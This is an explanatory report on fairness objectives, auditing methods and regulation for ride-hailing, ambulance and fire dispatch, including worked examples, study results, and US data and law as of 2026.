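Equal waits ignore differences in need, as New York's fire closures showed. An objective can take need into account by giving each zone's requests a weight vᵢ:

minimize v₁λ₁W₁ + v₂λ₂W₂ + …

In the two-zone example, the operator would choose the 11–5 split if each request from the quiet zone counted as much as three from the busy zone. Equal waits would require a weight of nine. Expressing the choice as a weight makes the value judgment easier to debate. A weight of three might be reasonable if people in the quiet zone have no car or bus, but a weight of nine would be harder to defend.

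Weighting calls by medical need can also favor the busy zone and worsen the quiet zone's neglect, even when the weights are right. If the busy zone's emergency calls were twice as serious on average, the operator would choose a 14–2 split, and the quiet zone would wait 8.5 minutes instead of 6.9.

Medical and social need can also conflict. One aim Shehadeh and Snyder describe is for poorer groups to have no more unmet demand than richer ones. An ambulance service that gave extra weight to every call from a poor district could send its nearest crew to a sprained ankle there before a heart attack elsewhere. The service could avoid this by using medical urgency to decide which call comes first and social need to decide where to station ambulances.

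The weights should also reflect how much harm a delay does. Critics quoted in *Fire Department Performance Management* objected that the RAND fire models relied on calculated travel times instead of data on deaths, injuries and property damage. A department could use such data to set the weights, but the data would make a poor daily target because deaths are rare and depend on many things besides dispatch.

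### Taking turns

A service that can't treat everyone equally today may be able to do so over several days. Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, define each area's outcome as its average benefit over *T* rounds:

minimize unfairness of *y*, where *y* = (benefits in round 1 + … + benefits in round *T*) ÷ *T*

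In their simplest example, a planner gives one unit to one of two parties in each round. Suppose the unit is an ambulance, and a day with it brings the first district a benefit of 2 and the second a benefit of 1. The districts can't benefit equally on any single day, but if the first has the ambulance for one day and the second for two, each averages a benefit of two-thirds per day over the three days.

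Exact equality of benefit can take a long time to reach. With one ambulance and three districts that would benefit by 5, 4 and 3, a formula from Lodi and colleagues gives a minimum of 47 rounds. They assume in this case that a district benefits only when it has the ambulance, though in practice an ambulance in a neighboring district would help too.

Planners can also cap the inefficiency of each round, which Lodi and colleagues measure as

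inefficiency = (largest possible total benefit − this round's total) ÷ (largest possible total − smallest possible total)

This cap can defeat the purpose of taking turns. In the two-district example, sending the ambulance to the second district has an inefficiency of 1, the maximum, so any cap below 1 means the second district never gets the ambulance. A cap on the average inefficiency over all rounds would avoid this, because a more efficient round could balance a less efficient one.

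Lodi and colleagues prove that taking turns can't improve fairness if planners can divide the resource freely and benefits rise in proportion to it. In the two-zone example, where waits don't fall in proportion to the number of vehicles, taking turns is worse than a constant even split. Alternating between 13–3 and 3–13 splits would give each zone an average wait of 5.1 minutes, compared with 4.2 minutes if each zone always had eight vehicles.

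A more basic objection to taking turns with ambulances is that good cover tomorrow doesn't help someone whose heart stops today. Taking turns suits services that the same people use repeatedly and can wait for, such as same-day delivery slots. Lodi and colleagues apply their method to ambulance stations and limit how much the plan can change from one round to the next. Their main experimental result is that the method finds such plans much faster than a simple approach does, which doesn't show whether patients would get better service.

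### What tests on ride-hailing data found

HCRide, the dispatch system designed by Jiang and colleagues, tries to shorten waits and make them fairer while respecting where drivers like to work. Its software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward for each order:

reward = −(1 − *s*) × wait − *s* × average of (wait − benchmark)²

Here *s* sets how much fairness counts, and the average covers passengers in the same region and hour. The benchmark is the wait the system treats as fair there.

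The researchers tested HCRide on 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York. They also tested two variants, one that aimed for equal waits everywhere and one that used max-min. The table shows improvements over a simple system that minimizes waits only in the current time slot.

| Fairness goal | Shorter average wait, Shenzhen | Smaller gap between regions, Shenzhen | Shorter average wait, New York | Smaller gap between regions, New York |
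|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Max-min | 5.4% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| HCRide's benchmark | 5.5% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 15.1% |

Oddly, the variant designed to equalize waits reduced the gap least. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because their benchmark makes better use of local information. Alternatively, the fairness measure may favor systems that aim for the benchmark. All three versions include a fairness goal, so comparing them doesn't show how much adding one worsens other outcomes.

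The benchmark for a fair wait is a more serious problem. It rises with the number of passengers in a region and falls with the number of drivers who prefer to work there, based on their past driving. Suppose two regions have 20 passengers each, but ten drivers prefer the first and only two prefer the second. Unless the operator adjusts the formula, the fair wait is five times as long in the second region, so if 3 minutes is fair in the first, 15 minutes is fair in the second. The system could then rate service as fair in a neighborhood that drivers have long avoided.

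In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) focused on repositioning idle cars. Their objective adds up the distance that idle cars travel, the distance to pickups and a penalty for unmet demand. The last two terms have more weight in certain zones, based partly on the zones' racial makeup and poverty. They simulated 2,000 vehicles in Manhattan's 63 taxi zones on one day in June 2019.

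| Forecasting method | Average wait | Standard deviation of waits between zones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8 s | 22.5 s |
| Fairness-adjusted, main result | 89.4 s | 21.1 s |
| Fairness-adjusted, smallest spread | 90.4 s | 20.6 s |

The main result is a 6.5 percent smaller spread with a slightly shorter average wait, though both changes are tiny in seconds. The researchers chose this version from 14 that they tried on the same day, so some of the improvement may be luck. Even with a perfect forecast of demand, the spread was 22.1 seconds, larger than in the main result. All the versions used the fairness-weighted objective, so the comparison tests fairer forecasts and provides little evidence about the drawbacks of the weights. Manhattan is also a poor place to study neglect, since the average simulated wait was only a minute and a half.

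*Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) reports that, on New York taxi data, optimizing for fairness between drivers served more riders than leading existing methods, both in total and in the worst-off neighborhood.

No system can beat the lowest possible average wait or the largest possible number of riders served, so the price of fairness can't be negative. When a fairer system improves the average, as in these results, the system it replaced must have fallen short of the best. This is plausible because dispatch software has to act before it knows the next requests, and a fairness goal may spread vehicles out and leave the system better prepared for them. But another change might have improved the average even more without closing the gap.

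Kong and colleagues tested their distance penalty on artificial problems and on school and health-center planning in Henan Province, China. They found that the penalty made distances much more equal and increased travel only slightly. This agrees with the Manhattan commuting model and with the two-zone example, where the first steps toward equality lost little efficiency.

None of these studies reports a trial in live service. They suggest that a moderate amount of equality would delay customers only slightly, but they leave out what a company would have to pay independent drivers to wait in quiet areas. Rider's model, which New York used to decide where to cut service, remains the best-documented case of an adjustable fairness objective in use.

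### How boundaries can hide a badly served district

Most of these objectives compare zones, so someone has to draw the boundaries. Suppose the busy zone contains two equal districts, A and B, with 45 requests an hour each. The quiet zone contains districts C, with 8 requests an hour, and D, with 2. The operator makes the zones' average waits as equal as it can, then minimizes the average wait within each zone.

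| Zones | Vehicles in A, B, C and D | Average wait in each zone | Longest wait in any district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate districts | 4, 4, 4 and 4 | 4.2 min | 4.2 min |
| A with B, C with D | 5, 4, 5 and 2 | 4.0 and 4.2 min | 6.0 min |
| A with C, B with D | 7, 6, 2 and 1 | 3.6 and 3.7 min | 8.5 min |

The last plan is almost perfectly equal between zones and has the shortest average waits, yet people in D wait more than twice as long as people in B. People in D make so few requests that their long waits barely change the zone's average. An operator that could draw its own boundaries would have a strong reason to pair each quiet district with a busy one.

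Rider's model partly protects against this. Walker says the model's regions should be compact and have similar fire hazards and alarm rates throughout, which would rule out combining B and D. But each region must also contain at least two fire companies, so it can't be very small. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) adds that the model can't evaluate specific sites for companies. The model can equalize average travel times between regions while one corner of a region stays far from any firehouse.

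A very small zone with two requests an hour may have a bad average wait one day because of a single late car. For small areas, planners can apply the floor to expected travel times, which they can calculate without waiting for requests. They can compare recorded waits over larger areas or longer periods.

### Meeting the target without improving the service

An operator can meet a service floor by serving fewer people. Suppose the floor requires an average wait of no more than 6 minutes, and a quiet zone gets ten requests an hour. Six riders near the available cars wait 5 minutes and four on the outskirts wait 12, so the average is 7.8 minutes and the zone fails. If the app refuses the four distant riders, the average falls to 5 minutes and the zone passes. Raising prices on the outskirts until those riders give up would have the same effect.

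Shehadeh and Snyder mention a constraint that would help, a limit on unmet demand in any area. With a limit of 10 percent, the operator in this example could refuse only one of the four riders. The limit would still not account for people who have stopped opening the app, so the floor should also cover the expected wait at addresses where no one requests a ride.

A floor can also become the normal level of service, because once every zone is within 12 minutes, an operator using the least-average objective has little reason to improve a quiet zone further. A loose floor may have no effect. In the original two-zone example, any floor of seven minutes or more would leave the 13–3 split unchanged.

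Operators can manipulate measures of inequality in a different way, by slowing down their best service. If every zone waits 20 minutes, the gap is zero. Shehadeh and Snyder point out that the common measures also don't account for which zones have the long waits. If a rich and a poor zone of equal weight swap waits, the standard deviation stays the same. Guo and colleagues' standard deviation between zones therefore can't show whether Manhattan's poorer neighborhoods gained. The range is the difference between the longest and shortest waits, so it leaves out every zone in between.

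### Paid rides and emergencies

For paid rides, the best objective is probably to minimize the average wait, with a service floor in every small area and a limit on refused requests. A late car is usually an inconvenience, so making most riders wait much longer for exact equality would be hard to justify. In the two-zone example, a six-minute floor raises the average wait by less than 1 percent. Minimizing squared waits would produce the same split and would still reward improvements after every zone met the floor, but a floor is easier to explain to the public. The objective should not value a minute by what riders will pay to avoid it, since that would draw more cars toward richer areas. In remote zones where even a modest floor would lose money, a city that wants service may have to pay for it.

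Emergency services should first minimize delay weighted by medical harm, because a minute's delay can harm one patient far more than another. They also need to limit the wait for urgent calls in every small area. If calls in the busy zone are twice as serious, a six-minute limit changes the split between the busy and quiet zones from 14–2 to 12–4. This shortens the quiet zone's wait from 8.5 to 6 minutes and raises the harm-weighted average wait by about 3 percent. Meeting such a limit with ambulances may be too expensive in a remote village, where trained volunteers or a fire crew with a defibrillator might reach a cardiac arrest patient sooner than any affordable ambulance could.

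## How can an audit detect neglect, and what can a regulator require?

A service floor protects a neighborhood only if someone outside the company can check that the company meets it. Outsiders have four main sources of evidence, and each misses some unmet demand.

### Four sources of evidence

Paired tests are best for finding person-level gaps. In Seattle, Ge and colleagues gave every tester an identical phone on the same network, photographed each tester against a plain white background, and randomly chose which service each tour began with. These controls make it hard to attribute a difference in service to anything but the rider. But each observation requires someone to take a trip, and testers on the same corner can't detect a place-level gap.

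Wait times quoted by apps are much cheaper to collect, because an auditor can gather them all over a city without ordering a car, even in places where nobody takes trips. But the company's own software produces the quotes, and they don't include later refusals or cancellations. CNT, which used quotes in Chicago, also cautions that a service can be available to people who can't use it because they can't afford it or it doesn't suit their disability.

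Trip records cover only the rides that customers actually took. A company's internal logs can also include people who opened the app and left, offers that drivers declined, and the position of every idle car. The invented figures below describe 1,000 people in a quiet district who want a ride during one week.

| What happens | People | Where an auditor could find them |
|---|---|---|
| They have given up on the app and don't open it | 200 | Only in a survey of residents |
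| They open it and leave after seeing the price or wait | 300 | Company logs |
| They request a ride and get no car | 100 | Company logs, request records |
| They take a trip | 400 | Company logs, request records, trip records |

Trip records would miss 600 of these people, and even the logs would miss 200. The main weakness of logs is that the company controls them and can choose what to release. A regulator that can demand the raw logs should still order some test rides and check that the logs record them correctly.

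### Designing the audit

The auditor first defines the service, such as an ordinary car for immediate pickup, and how to measure the wait. The wait should run from the first request until the car that takes the rider arrives. Suppose one driver accepts but cancels after eight minutes, and another arrives four minutes later. If the clock restarted with each driver, the auditor would record a wait of four minutes instead of twelve.

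Next, the auditor chooses the zones before seeing any results, and keeps them the same in later audits. The zones should be small enough that a busy district's results don't mask those of a quiet one, and the operator should have no part in drawing them.

The auditor then counts every request, whether or not it led to a trip. Failed requests have no wait time, so an average has to leave them out or use a made-up figure. Medians and the slowest tenth avoid this problem because the auditor can rank a failed request as longer than any completed one. In another invented case, two zones have 100 requests each:

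| | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a car | 98 | 85 |
| Average wait for those that did | 5.5 min | 6 min |
| Median, all requests | 5 min | 6 min |
| Time within which 90% got a car | 9 min | Never reached |

The averages differ by only half a minute, but in Zone 2 the slowest tenth of requests never got a car at all.

Companies often don't know their customers' race, so auditors estimate it from where people live. This works well enough for comparing neighborhoods, since an audit can report longer waits in majority-Black zones without knowing who made each request. Estimating the race of riders this way is riskier because they may not be representative of the people who live around them. In a survey reported in the City of Chicago's *2020 E-Scooter Pilot Evaluation* (2021), 59 percent of riders were white and 11 percent were Black, while about a third of the city's residents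 were white and 30 percent were Black. Ride-hailing customers may differ less from their neighbors, but an auditor should survey some of them to find out.

The auditor also needs to compare zones on the same type of vehicle at the same hours, or on ambulance calls of the same urgency. Otherwise a zone where most people travel at rush hour could look neglected only because most of its trips fall at a busy time.

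Before looking at the results, the auditor sets a trigger, such as a median wait 50 percent above the city's. Suppose there are 20 zones, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent across zones and quarters. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 64 percent. Requiring a zone to exceed the trigger in two separate quarters lowers that chance to about 5 percent. Waiting for a second quarter is too slow for ambulances, where one bad quarter should be enough to start an inquiry. The auditor repeats the audit on a fixed schedule and after any large change to the fleet or service area.

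### How many requests are enough?

Suppose waits have a standard deviation of four minutes, and an auditor wants to detect a difference of one minute between two groups. The usual formula is

requests per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the groups wait equally long (5 percent significance). The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true one-minute difference at 80 percent (80 percent power). The audit therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 250 requests per group. Detecting a half-minute difference would take four times as many, about 1,000 per group.

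An auditor has to calculate the sample size for rates separately. To detect a rise in cancellations from 5 to 10 percent with the same significance and power, the auditor needs about 430 requests per group.

These figures assume that every request is independent, but requests by the same tester tend to resemble each other. If each tester makes 25 requests and 5 percent of the variation in waits comes from differences between testers, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, which raises the 250 requests per group to 550. Hiring more testers who each make fewer requests would be more efficient.

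Testing 20 zones with 250 rides in each would take 5,000 rides, so an audit of a whole city usually has to rely on records. But with about 230,000 recorded requests per group, the same test would usually detect a two-second difference, which no rider would notice. The trigger should therefore depend on the size of the gap as well as statistical significance.

### The trap in adjusting for demand

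A company can argue that customers in a neighborhood wait longer only because few people there request rides, and ask the auditor to adjust for demand. If long waits drove customers away, the adjustment hides the neglect. In an invented example, drivers have avoided a city's East neighborhood for years, and half of its customers have stopped requesting rides.

| | Residents per square kilometer | Requests an hour | Wait |
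|---|---|---|---|
| West | 5,000 | 80 | 4 min |
| East | 5,000 | 40 | 8 min |
| Outer suburb | 1,000 | 40 | 8 min |

An auditor who compares zones with the same number of requests will match East with the outer suburb and find no gap, while one who compares zones with the same population density will match East with West and find a gap of four minutes. Statisticians call the number of requests a bad control because it is partly a result of the service the auditor is judging. Past trips, past profits and the number of drivers in a zone have the same flaw.

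When an audit compares waits across neighborhoods, adjusting for population density is usually safe because dispatch rarely changes where people live. But if poor fire protection leads to the loss of homes, as critics say it did in the Bronx, the adjustment would hide some of the damage. Even a sound adjustment doesn't shorten anyone's wait, so an audit should report the unadjusted gap in waits first and then show how much each adjustment changes it.

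The best way to find out whether poor service is suppressing demand is to improve the service and see whether requests rise. A regulator could have the operator keep extra cars for several months in a zone chosen at random from a list of quiet zones, and compare requests there with requests in the other zones on the list. A trial of a week or two would be too short, because people who have given up on the app need time to notice the change.

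### What cities already collect

Chicago's rules come closest to measuring unmet demand. The city requires ride-hailing companies to report when each passenger requested a ride and whether they wanted a shared, private or wheelchair-accessible one. Companies must include a trip ID only if the request led to a trip, so the city should be able to count the requests that failed.

The public can't do the same, because the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* dataset contains only trips. The city also withholds some census tracts and rounds fares to the nearest $2.50. It rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes, so most waits would be impossible to measure even if the data included request times.

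New York's public records are better for studying waits. For each Uber or Lyft trip, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission gives the times of the request and the pickup. It gives the driver's arrival time only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, so for other trips the interval includes the time the rider took to get to the car. An auditor would also have to exclude rides booked in advance. A bigger limitation is that the records cover only trips, so they omit failed requests.

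Regulators' data can also contain mistakes. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission warns in its user guide that technology companies supplied its taxi records and that it can't guarantee their accuracy.

California's public robotaxi reports omit the number of trips in each census tract. Public data also generally leave out unmet demand, though California's count of failed requests for wheelchair-accessible rides is a useful exception. A similar count for all riders, broken down by small area, would be the most valuable addition to public data in all three places.

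### New York's green taxis

Regulators can also require service directly. New York tried to get taxis to neglected areas by restricting where new ones could work. The city began issuing permits for green taxis in 2013 to increase service in northern Manhattan and the outer boroughs, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Street Hail Livery Pilot Final Report* (2025). These taxis could not pick up street hails in the rest of Manhattan or at the airports. State law also required the commission to publish a market analysis before issuing the second and third batches of permits.

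Green taxis made 5.8 million trips in their first year, according to the Associated Press' *Outer-boro cabs make 5.8 million trips in 1st year*. Most trips stayed within one borough, including 1.4 million of the 1.6 million in Queens, so the cars weren't just taking people into Manhattan.

A permit that keeps drivers out of the busiest area doesn't make them go to the quietest ones. Brooklyn Magazine's *Green Cabs Have The Same Problem As Yellow Cabs* described a map of green cabs' GPS data that showed poor service in East New York, Red Hook, Jamaica and other neighborhoods. The city's taxi commission expected coverage to improve as it released more cars.

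Green taxis then almost disappeared. Daily trips fell from a peak of 57,637 in May 2015 to 1,304 in February 2026, when only 522 cars were still working (Staten Islander, 2026). The commission links the decline to the rise of app services. Uber and Lyft trips were still growing in every borough except Manhattan in the year to January 2026 (New York City, 2026). Many riders therefore probably switched to something they preferred, though we can't tell from the trip counts whether people without smartphones or bank cards were left worse off.

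A second attempt began in 2023, with cheaper permits for cars that took only prearranged trips. With a few exceptions, those trips couldn't start in the Manhattan core. The commission issued 3,509 permits, but only 915 drivers joined a dispatch company that would work under the restrictions, and 563 permits were in use by June 2025. Permits weren't enough to create a service, because drivers also had to be able to make a living from it. Uber and Lyft didn't take part, so the drivers had no access to the largest sources of requests.

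### Half of Chicago's scooters

In its 2019 scooter trial, Chicago instead required each of ten companies to place half of its fleet in two priority areas every morning. None did so consistently, according to the city's *E-Scooter Pilot Evaluation Summary* (2020). Scooters also left these areas during the day, as people rode them out or companies moved them.

For the 2020 trial, the city chose three companies and checked their fleets in the morning and the afternoon. It divided a larger priority area, about 45 percent of the trial zone, into 20 parts and required each company to keep 2.5 percent of its scooters in each part.

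| | Bird | Lime | Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with at least half of scooters in the priority area | 44.7% | 72.4% | 98.8% |
| Average share there, September | 44.7% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Average share there, November | 57.6% | 53.4% | 55.9% |
| Citations, for all violations | 247 | 8 | 1 |

Warnings alone didn't bring Bird into compliance, but its share rose above half after the city began issuing citations in October. In mid-October, when the fleets were near their largest, almost the whole priority area was within a five-minute walk of a scooter. The rule changed where companies put their scooters, although Bird never met the requirement for all 20 parts.

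In Chicago's 2020 scooter trial, the priority area had 53 percent of the scooters but only 23 percent of the trips. City figures imply that a scooter there made about one trip every four days, compared with about one a day elsewhere. One critic told Smart Cities Dive that the city had required scooters to be available but not affordable. At 19 cents a minute plus a $1 starting fee, the average 28-minute ride in the priority area cost $6.32, more than a bus or train ticket. The trial lasted only four months during the pandemic, so it can't show how many people would have started riding if the scooters had stayed.

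A company can meet a rule about shares without improving service for anyone. If 450 of its 1,000 scooters are in the priority area, it can reach 50 percent by removing 100 from elsewhere. Chicago guarded against this by also requiring each company to have at least 3,000 scooters, and 59 of Bird's citations were for having too few.

### Response-time zones for ambulances

Contracts with private ambulance companies can require crews to reach a set share of urgent calls, such as 90 percent, within a time limit for each zone, with fines for falling short. Separate zones prevent fast responses downtown from making up for slow ones in the suburbs. Within a zone, though, fast responses can still make up for slow ones, so a company could be late to every call from a small village and still pass.

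Results for smaller zones depend more on chance. In a zone with 20 calls a month, a company with a true on-time rate of 92 percent would fail the standard in about a fifth of months. It would fail about a tenth of the time if it were judged on a full year of calls. A contract can handle this by checking small zones over a year and investigating every very late response when it happens.

If a contract excuses delays caused by traffic, bad weather or crowded hospitals, the published on-time rate can look good even when patients wait a long time. The regulator should publish the rate both with and without the exempted calls. To find out whether the fines shorten waits, it would also need response times from before the contract and from similar areas without such a contract.

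### What the law requires in late 2026

A gap in service isn't necessarily illegal. The traditional duty to serve applies mainly to refusals. In most American cities, taxi drivers must pick up any passenger while on duty, but Ge and colleagues note that this rule is hard to enforce. The rule also doesn't require any taxi to be nearby. Public emergency services answer calls from everyone in their area, but American courts have generally found no constitutional right to a prompt response. Residents who want a guaranteed response time therefore need to have it written into a local law, permit or contract.

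Claims of racial discrimination have become harder to bring without proof of intent. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Federal agencies long interpreted it to cover disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group, whatever the intent. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce the Justice Department's disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to the government.

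The federal government has now largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules on December 10, 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on June 11, 2026, including for decisions about where to put facilities. The Department of Health and Human Services followed on July 24, according to LeadingAge (2026), which could affect ambulance services that receive its funds. A federal judge in Louisiana has also permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain disparate-impact requirements against organizations in the state (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*).

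The Department of Transportation argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old rules raised compliance costs and pushed organizations to take race into account. Laurel Paget-Seekins of the advocacy group Public Advocates replies that transit agencies make decisions that look neutral but still devastate communities of color. Without disparate-impact analysis, she says in the Lassen News article *U.S. Department of Transportation stops asking who gets left behind*, "the harm doesn't disappear." She is right that an agency is less likely to find a gap if it has no duty to look for one. However, the change does not prevent cities from measuring waits by neighborhood.

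The Constitution still forbids intentional discrimination in public services, and a federal law from 1866 forbids intentional racial discrimination in private contracts. Audit figures can support a discrimination claim but seldom prove one alone, because a company can usually cite costs or demand as its reason. Internal messages about why it left out a neighborhood would be much stronger evidence.

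Some states go further than federal law. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over policies with a discriminatory effect. In 2013 an appeals court allowed residents to use it to challenge slow police responses in Chicago's minority neighborhoods. The act doesn't cover private companies such as Uber or Amazon.

Disability law depends less on intent. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires transport companies to make reasonable changes for disabled riders, and drivers can't refuse a guide dog. Where federal transport rules require equivalent service, equivalence depends on response times, fares and the area served, which an audit would also compare. But taxi companies don't have to buy wheelchair-accessible cars, and ride-hailing companies have disputed how far the act applies to them. Chicago's request records and New York's arrival times would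 help show whether wheelchair users get similar service.

Consumer law has produced the clearest recent result, Amazon's settlement in Washington, D.C. The claim by the DC Office of the Attorney General relied heavily on delivery records for each ZIP code. But the case depended on Amazon having sold a fast service. A ride-hailing app that truthfully quotes a 20-minute wait deceives nobody, so consumer law would do little to help the people waiting.

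A regulator's safest approach under current law is to set service floors that apply to every small area. Such a floor would protect a badly served Black neighborhood without mentioning race. A public agency would face a much greater risk in court if it required an objective function that weights zones by their racial makeup, like the one researchers tested in Manhattan.

### Privacy, safety and cost

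Companies have good reason to worry about privacy, since the exact time and place of a trip can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they visited. A regulator can report waits without publishing these details by calculating each wait from the exact times, rounding it to the nearest minute and releasing only monthly figures for each zone. If a quiet zone has too few requests to protect people's identities, combining several months is better than merging the zone with a busier one, because merging would hide the service gap.

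Some audits need no personal data. Chicago enforced its scooter rule by tracking scooters, and the trip data included no personal information about riders. A robotaxi regulator could similarly check where idle cars wait. Companies may still object that competitors would learn from the data. Publishing it a few months late would reduce that problem, and the regulator could still have the full records immediately.

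Amazon withdrew its trucks in Washington for safety reasons, citing targeted carjackings and other crimes against drivers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*. A regulator shouldn't order workers into serious danger to meet a service target, but it can ask for incident figures and for evidence that a smaller change wouldn't be enough. An exclusion could expire after 90 days unless the company shows that the danger continues. Kelley Drye adds that concern for safety doesn't remove the duty to give customers clear and accurate information.

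The cost of an audit is modest for a large service. Chicago charged scooter companies $1 per scooter per day to cover its administrative costs, which would come to about $900,000 for the average fleet over the 2020 trial, or nearly $1.70 per trip. That is a lot for a small service. But Chicago has tens of millions of app rides a year, so a fee of one cent per ride would raise several hundred thousand dollars. Most of the work would be automatic once the companies reported waits and failed requests in a standard format.

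Providing the service can cost far more than measuring it. A company that has to keep cars in a remote district may raise prices elsewhere or leave the city. If a company would lose money by meeting the minimum service level, the city could ask companies to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept to meet it. The contract could tie each payment to the audited waits and failed requests, so the company gets the full subsidy only if the cars come.
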